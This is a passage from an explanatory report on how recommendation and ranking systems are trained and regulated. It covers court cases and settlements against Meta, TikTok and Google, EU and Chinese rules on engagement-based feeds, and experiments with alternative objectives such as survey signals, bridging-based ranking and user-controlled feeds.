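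The option affects only people who find it and keep it on. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users' chosen feed in place. The DSA doesn't require platforms to report how many people use the option. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24% of participants had already chosen the chronological feed. They were Americans who had agreed to take part in a study, so this figure is a poor guide to take-up in Europe.

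Laws passed in New York and California in 2024 require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor a feed selected using information about that minor's behaviour. Without consent, a platform could show posts from accounts the child follows, in chronological order. This would replace the engagement objective with a simple rule for those children, which is a more direct intervention than requiring consent to use data. New York's ban starts 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which her office proposed in September 2025. California's law requires platforms to estimate users' ages from 2027.

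One objection to these laws is that chronological feeds are not clearly better for anyone. In the Meta experiments during the 2020 election, chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content. Another objection is that the laws restrict free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law to take effect while NetChoice, a trade group, continued to challenge it. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits.

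The free speech argument depends partly on how a feed works. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a company's content standards as expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. It left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". A company is therefore better protected if it argues that its ranking weights express its own judgement, but people who sue over addictive design can then hold it responsible for that judgement.

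### Verdicts, settlements and time limits

A young woman in Los Angeles brought one such lawsuit, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). She won $6 million from Meta and Google. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July.

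Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so one verdict of this size gives it little financial reason to change a ranking model. Cases brought by states involve much larger sums and come with design requirements. The table shows three such cases from the second half of 2026.

| Case | Payment | Limits on young people's use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, New Mexico court order | $567 million | 90 hours a month for under-18s |
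| Meta, settlement with 47 states | $17 billion | A daily cap, pauses, and no push notifications during weekday school hours |
| TikTok, settlement with Alabama | At least $100 million | Two hours a day, none between midnight and 6 a.m., and pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes |

A New Mexico judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal category more often applied to things like contaminated land (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the pollution factories produce. The order's requirements include warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties in March. Meta has no deadline for making the changes and says it will appeal.

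The limits would not affect a typical user much. Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, while Instagram's internal milestone for the average user in 2026 was 46 minutes a day. TikTok's two-hour limit in Alabama is slightly above the average of about 107 minutes a day that teenagers spent in the company's test of a time-limit tool. The limits are aimed at the heaviest users, who may well be the ones at most risk.

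A strict two-hour daily cap could weaken TikTok's incentive to make teenagers' feeds more compelling, because a more tempting video can't add to their viewing time once they reach the limit. Below the cap, however, the company gains as much from an extra minute as before, and it has a new reason to fit more ads into the time allowed.

The $17 billion settlement with Meta also includes age checks, stronger parental controls, limits on features such as "like" counts, and controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The sum is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Content controls can change which posts a child sees, but a platform can filter out harmful posts and still rank the rest by predicted engagement.

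Alabama's settlement with TikTok may come closer to changing the objective, but reports of its terms differ. Teenagers in the state will have the option of a non-personalised feed, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. That would leave TikTok's usual ranking as the default, so the effect would depend on how many teenagers turn it off. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, instead describes an end to their customised For You page, which would remove personalised ranking for all of the state's teenagers who give their real age.

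Almost all of these measures depend on knowing who is a child, which can mean collecting more data. A US children's privacy law limits what Meta can ask of under-13s, even to find out their age. Huamani and Schuettler quote law professor Peter Ormerod, who says age verification can protect privacy but "is not easy" to do well.

### Europe's case against engagement ranking

In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA, including the first, in February, over features such as infinite scroll, and a second, in July, on the protection of minors. In July it also made a preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram over features that MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

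The third finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerns how it ranks videos. The more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, and the Commission thinks this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

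The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It doesn't prescribe an objective for feeds. The Commission says TikTok did neither the assessment nor the mitigation properly. The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition rather than any single video.

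They concluded that TikTok's own remedies don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok had also tested changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, and had withheld those changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. Regulators could use data on such a group to measure how much the changes reduced exposure and viewing time.

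The Commission wants TikTok to give priority to users' stated preferences when it recommends videos, and to rely less on behaviour such as viewing time. This would change the objective, or at least the weights, but it would be difficult to implement. Someone who watches 300 videos a day and presses "not interested" once gives TikTok 300 viewing times and one explicit signal, so TikTok would have to ask people more often or give each answer far more weight. Recommendations might also become less angry but more one-sided, as in the experiment by Milli and colleagues.

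These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. It called the February findings "categorically false". If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion. That is large enough to outweigh the revenue lost from a modest drop in European viewing time.

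Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting change needs binding rules for the whole industry. The Commission proposed such rules in September 2026 in its KIDS Act, which would ban social media and video platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. The Act would also bar designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

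The word "solely" could make the ban on engagement ranking easy to satisfy. A platform could give 99% of the weight to predicted viewing time and 1% to survey answers, and the order of videos would hardly change. To prevent this, regulators would need to set a minimum weight for other signals or measure the effect on what children see. They would also need access to the models, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

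The KIDS Act won't become law until the Parliament and member states agree to it. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes that one feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, each with its own requirements. Large companies can afford lawyers to work out which requirements apply. The DSA's existing rules on protecting minors exempt micro and small enterprises, which reduces the burden on start-ups but leaves children on small platforms with less protection.

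### Prices set with personal data

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses to tell customers when they use personal data to set individual prices. The notice must read: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Businesses can still train their models to find the most profitable price for each person.

The notice could affect prices anyway if customers dislike it. In the earlier example based on ZipRecruiter, the expected revenue from a business was $37 at a price of $249 and $25 at $99. If the notice reduced the chance of a subscription at $249 from 15% to 9%, expected revenue at that price would fall to about $22. The company would then do better to charge everyone $99 and leave out the notice, even though its objective would be the same.

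Customers may not react that strongly. "Sponsored" labels had only a weak effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. People may also get used to a notice that appears on many products, as they have with cookie banners.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the law on free speech grounds, arguing that the wording of the required notice makes harmless discounts sound sinister. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The retailers have a point about the wording, since the notice doesn't tell customers whether the algorithm raised or lowered their price. A more useful notice would show the standard price next to the personal one.

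### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has gone furthest in directly regulating what recommendation systems are trained to do. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have banned companies from using models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must also let people switch off personalised recommendations, and can't use data about customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

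The ban on encouraging addiction probably didn't end training for engagement. In 2025, three years after the rules took effect, Kuaishou's engineers were still rewarding OneRec for predicted engagement. This shows that such training can continue under the ban, though it doesn't prove that Kuaishou broke the rules.

In November 2024 Chinese authorities began a campaign against addictive recommendations, feeds that narrow people's interests, and unfair price differences. The following year Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published an explanation of its ranking score. It said the score rewards videos that people save and return to, which may favour useful ones. Regulatory pressure may have changed the objective, but a company might make the same change to keep its users, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered.

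The Chinese rules also require algorithms to promote "mainstream values", which in practice gives the government influence over political content. Regulators who can set a feed's objective to protect users' health can also set it for their own purposes. This risk is a stronger objection than the cost of compliance, and it exists to some degree under any law that lets officials decide what a feed should reward.

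### Sharing Google's search data

The remedy in *United States v. Google* instead gives more companies the data. Judge Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index (its database of web pages) and some of its records of what users click and hover over. He excluded data about ads. Google must also supply search results to qualified competitors for up to five years while they build their own systems. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for no more than 40% of its queries, according to the Congressional Research Service.

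Mehta settled the details in December 2025 and did not give Google all the restrictions it wanted. Google had asked for a licence forbidding competitors to sell or pass on the data. Mehta agreed in general but let competitors ask a technical committee for exceptions (Courthouse News, *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy*). He also refused to let Google reject terms for supplying results by calling them out of the ordinary. DuckDuckGo had warned that Google could use that power against search engines that promise users privacy. To qualify, a company must show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. The judgment lasts six years.

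The data could help small search engines a lot, especially with rare queries, where they have too few clicks of their own to tell which result people prefer.

A competitor would probably use the data as Google does, by training a model to predict which results people will choose. The model might also learn some of Google's ranking patterns, because the competitor can't run experiments on Google's page to measure and correct for position bias. The order would therefore spread training on click data to more companies without giving any of them a new objective.

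Competition could still change which systems companies release. Google concluded in 2020 that it could let search quality fall significantly without losing search revenue. If people had a good alternative, the same decline would drive some of them away, and a change that raised ad revenue but degraded results would look worse in a launch review. This is the best argument that sharing data could benefit searchers. It is weaker if the new competitors also depend on ads, because they would have the same incentive to crowd their pages with them.

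Sharing search logs also puts privacy at risk. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Mehta's order requires privacy safeguards before Google shares its data, but stronger safeguards usually remove more of the rare queries that competitors need most. Google also objects that competitors could profit from its work without doing their own, which might discourage both from investing.

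Others think the remedy is too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that Google broke the law but kept the assets that make it powerful. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in court. In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's business in software that websites and advertisers use to trade ads, although Google had illegally maintained a monopoly there too.

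Both sides have appealed in the search case. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but bar Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it competed on merit and that this "disposes of this case". In the lower court, the two sides are still disputing how to carry out its order, and Google says enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

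Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, the legal basis for sharing the data disappears. If the government wins, competitors would get access to data on past clicks, and Google may also have to stop paying for default placement, which would reduce the number of new clicks it receives.

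## Design changes: which alternative objectives have been tested

Laws have rarely changed what platforms train their systems to do, but some companies have made such changes themselves, and researchers have tested others. Most of these changes alter the label or the ranking score, and few alter the launch metric, so a company could still reject a feed because people use it less, even if they prefer it.

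### Asking viewers what they thought

When YouTube began to count watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss, but later decided that watch time was also inadequate because people regretted some of what they watched. In 2021 YouTube said on its blog that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would rate each video.

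Using valued watch time as the training label counts only the time spent by viewers who would rate a video highly. Suppose a gossip video holds people for 400 seconds on average and 30% of them would rate it highly, while a bicycle repair tutorial holds them for 300 seconds and 80% would. The gossip video has more watch time, but if ratings don't depend on how long people watch, it averages 120 seconds of valued watch time and the tutorial averages 240. YouTube still uses clicks, watch time and likes alongside predicted ratings. Its post doesn't give the weight on predicted ratings or report any test of their effect.

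Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers grouped the answers into two categories and trained a small model to predict them. The small model uses the main model's predictions of what people will do, so it can learn which combinations of behaviour go with real interest. Its output is an extra term in the ranking score.

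Facebook's earlier rules were right 48% of the time when they identified a video as matching someone's interests, compared with 63% for the new model. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The change therefore does not seem to have hurt Meta's business. But Meta trained the model to predict answers to its interest survey, so better survey ratings are weaker evidence than improvement on an independent measure. The company also continued to judge the change by retention, meaning whether people keep coming back.

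TikTok has used surveys to find videos that people don't want. After it launched a model trained on the responses, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate at which surveyed users called videos inappropriate by 2.06%, according to *USM* (2024).

Surveys have their own weaknesses. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. One platform said its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Wording matters too. Most posts pass a test as easy as "worth your time", so the answers don't separate good posts from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because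 the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey provided little independent check on Facebook's judgement.

### Quality signals that take months to pay off

A platform can also add a quality score to its ranking, which, unlike a predicted like, is the same for every viewer. The score might come from paid raters or from a classifier that recognises clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms use such scores, and that many insiders think the scores increase long-term retention even when they reduce use at first. The best public evidence comes from two long experiments.

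| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from a random group's ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change using experiments that run for one or two weeks. If they had relied on such early results, Facebook would have dropped its quality terms and YouTube would have kept recommending tabloid videos. Some companies therefore also keep a group of users on the old system for 6 to 12 months and judge a team by the difference between that group and users on the new system. These tests run longer but don't necessarily measure anything different.

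Changes like these affect what people see more than how they feel. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook's much larger switch to "meaningful social interactions" did not change general well-being in a survey of 100,000 people, and raised the number who gave the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5%.

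### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, because a post's popularity is weak evidence of its quality if its fans all come from one political side. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, in which volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes.

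A simple average would favour the side with more raters. X instead trains a model to predict each rating:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model X uses to score notes is trained without data on anyone's politics. Training adjusts the model's values to reduce the squared error of its predictions, which gives similar viewpoints to raters who tend to agree. It also penalises large helpfulness values more heavily than large slants, so the model attributes approval to slant where it can. X shows a note only if its helpfulness value is high enough.

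Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All of the 80 and none of the 20 find the first note helpful, while 65% of each group find the second helpful. The first note has the higher average, 80% to 65%. Leaving aside the overall average, the raters' generosity and the penalties, the model fits the first note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. It fits the second note with a helpfulness of 0.65 and no slant, so the second note ranks higher.

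The training objective is still accurate prediction, as it is for clicks, but the ranking score leaves out the part of the prediction that depends on viewpoint. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that this method selected notes that people rated as more helpful and that did more to correct false beliefs. Its main drawback is that it can hide an accurate note if one side rejects it.

Other researchers have looked for similar qualities in the text itself. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), readers found comments more respectful, trustworthy and interesting when they were sorted by traits such as constructiveness. But comments and notes are a small part of what people see, so neither result shows what would happen to a whole feed.

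### Reranking feeds without the platform

Researchers can test changes to a whole feed with a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors, explains the technique, which they used on X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more.

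People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount. Effects in both directions are stronger evidence than an effect in one, but ten days is too short to show whether people would gradually use X less.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, each person had either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives:

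- posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned moved up
- the same, with insults and outrage moved down
- political posts replaced by ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts replaced by ones that a language model expected both parties to value
- extra news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum

Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, offsetting about two and a half years of rising American polarisation. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Ranking outrage lower and adding news each had a statistically significant effect, but showing posts chosen to appeal to both parties, the closest equivalent to Community Notes, did not.

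The platforms would have lost or gained very little. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X hadn't tuned its ranking perfectly for time spent, though some of the extra time may have shifted from people's phones, where the extension couldn't run. The drop on Facebook was much smaller than the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recorded when they hid toxic posts altogether.

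Polarisation fell slightly, but people's reported experiences on the platforms also worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among those who received extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. Ranking outrage lower had no clear effect on reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five changes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed, so the small effect on polarisation needs replication.

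### Feeds that users control

Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built for the social network Bluesky, lets users set the objective themselves. A user might ask for thoughtful posts by climate policy experts and no arguments about party politics. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules, and another step scores each post against the rules. The user can edit all of this and decide how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

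In a study lasting several weeks, 15 Bluesky users who built their own feeds found new content and avoided irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. They were probably more willing to make that effort than most people would be. SkyFeed and Graze, two third-party services for Bluesky, also let people build feeds, but users have to think in terms of filters and keywords.

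Few people use even simple controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said only a few per cent of users adjusted their ranking settings. When Meta let people choose to hide "like" counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A well-chosen default may therefore help more people than a sophisticated tool.

Outside tools also depend on access that someone else controls. Gamba and colleagues describe how Manifest V3, Google's redesign of the Chrome extension system, replaced a flexible way of blocking web requests with a more limited one. Google cited security and performance, but the change also restricted ad blockers. Firefox kept the older method. A company that dislikes an outside feed can likewise make it harder to run, even without banning it.

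Users can also try to change a recommender by changing its data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Some campaigns ask people to do this for authors they believe an algorithm is suppressing.

This could work because, in the paper's model, a recommender with limited data learns only the strongest patterns. If 90 mainstream readers all like the same 10 popular books, the strength of that pattern is the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. If 10 other readers all like 10 niche books, the strength of their pattern is 10. A system that can learn only patterns stronger than 15 will recommend popular books to everyone. Mainstream readers can strengthen the weaker pattern by interacting with a niche book, but if they do it too much, the system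 may wrongly classify them as niche readers.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the niche readers improved considerably, with little loss of overall accuracy. In the model, the campaign also benefits the platform by increasing engagement. However, the platform's objective doesn't change. People with worse intentions could also use the same method.

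### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users tried to reduce late-night viewing by having 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking score of these videos for a random tenth of users until one had appeared in the person's feed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher, although only 18% of the group had received a reminder. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

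The researchers explain the result as forced exploration. Suppose a recommender estimates that someone has a 2% chance of watching a celebrity video, when the true figure is 20%. It rarely shows them one, so it gets little evidence to correct the estimate. When the campaign puts a celebrity video in the feed and the person watches it, the recommender treats this as a sign of their tastes and shows them more entertainment. The platform meant the video as advice, but its recommender could still use the response as training data.

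Recommendations in the eight weeks after the campaign fit this account. They shifted towards games, anime and sport, and away from news, books and cars. Categories that had been more closely associated with celebrity videos tended to gain more. People who never opened the app at night were unaffected, as was viewing of live streams, which a different system recommends.

The researchers inferred the mechanism because they couldn't observe the recommender's internal updates. Celebrity videos gained much less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The researchers expected the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the reminders may have worked partly as advertising for the platform.

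A platform could test whether forced exploration is the cause by keeping responses to the reminders out of the training data for half of the people who receive them. If it is, late-night use should rise less in that half. The experiment didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so some people may have enjoyed the extra videos. But the campaign failed at its stated aim, and a company that counted only how many people saw the reminders would have missed that.

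### Privacy methods that leave the objective alone

Some companies train models without collecting users' raw data. In on-device training, a phone adjusts its own copy of a model using records that stay on the phone. In federated learning, which researchers at Google described in 2016, each phone sends a server its changes to the model's parameters, and the server averages them to update a shared model. If three phones with equal amounts of data change a parameter by +0.2, +0.4 and −0.3, that parameter changes by +0.1 in the shared model.

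These changes can still reveal something about a person's data, so engineers may add differential privacy. This limits how much one person's records can affect the result. For any possible result of training,

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and a result has a 10% chance without your data, it has between about a 9% and an 11% chance with it. In practice, engineers cap each person's influence on the model and add random noise, usually under a slightly looser version of this rule. The noise makes uncommon patterns harder to learn, so people with unusual tastes may get worse recommendations.

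Both methods limit who can learn what someone did, but the label, training objective and launch metric can stay the same. A video app could use federated learning to predict watch time and then show each person the videos they are likely to watch longest, without anyone at the company seeing what they watched. Limits on data can still affect prices, as in Bergemann and Bonatti's model of advertising to cohorts, but only if they also stop sellers from learning what each person would pay.

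### Would subscriptions change the objective?

Charging users directly removes the reason to show them more ads. In theory it can also remove the reason to waste their time, as in the earlier example of a platform that charges for each visit. But most subscriptions charge by the month, so the company's income depends on how long people stay subscribed.

If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months. Cutting cancellations to 4% extends it to 25 months. At $10 a month, that adds $50 in revenue per subscriber. This gives a company reason to make its service more useful if that prevents cancellations, or more habit-forming if that works better. Netflix executives wrote in 2015 that the company judged the changes it tested partly by how long members watched, because viewing time was closely linked to retention. Subscription companies can also keep people by making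 it hard to leave. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel.

Advertising companies care about retention too. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because it brings people back more than chronological feeds do. Moving from advertising to subscriptions may therefore change the objective less than critics of advertising hope.

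Meta's choice of survey questions shows how a company can use even stated preferences to pursue retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions about videos. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of Meta's next-day retention predictions from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time didn't improve the predictions. Meta then used predicted answers to the question about returning to adjust its ranking. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

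That result seems good for users, and retention is probably a better goal than minutes watched, since people may stop returning to a feed full of clickbait. But a retention measure would also count people as satisfied when they return out of habit or, like many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, because they fear missing out.
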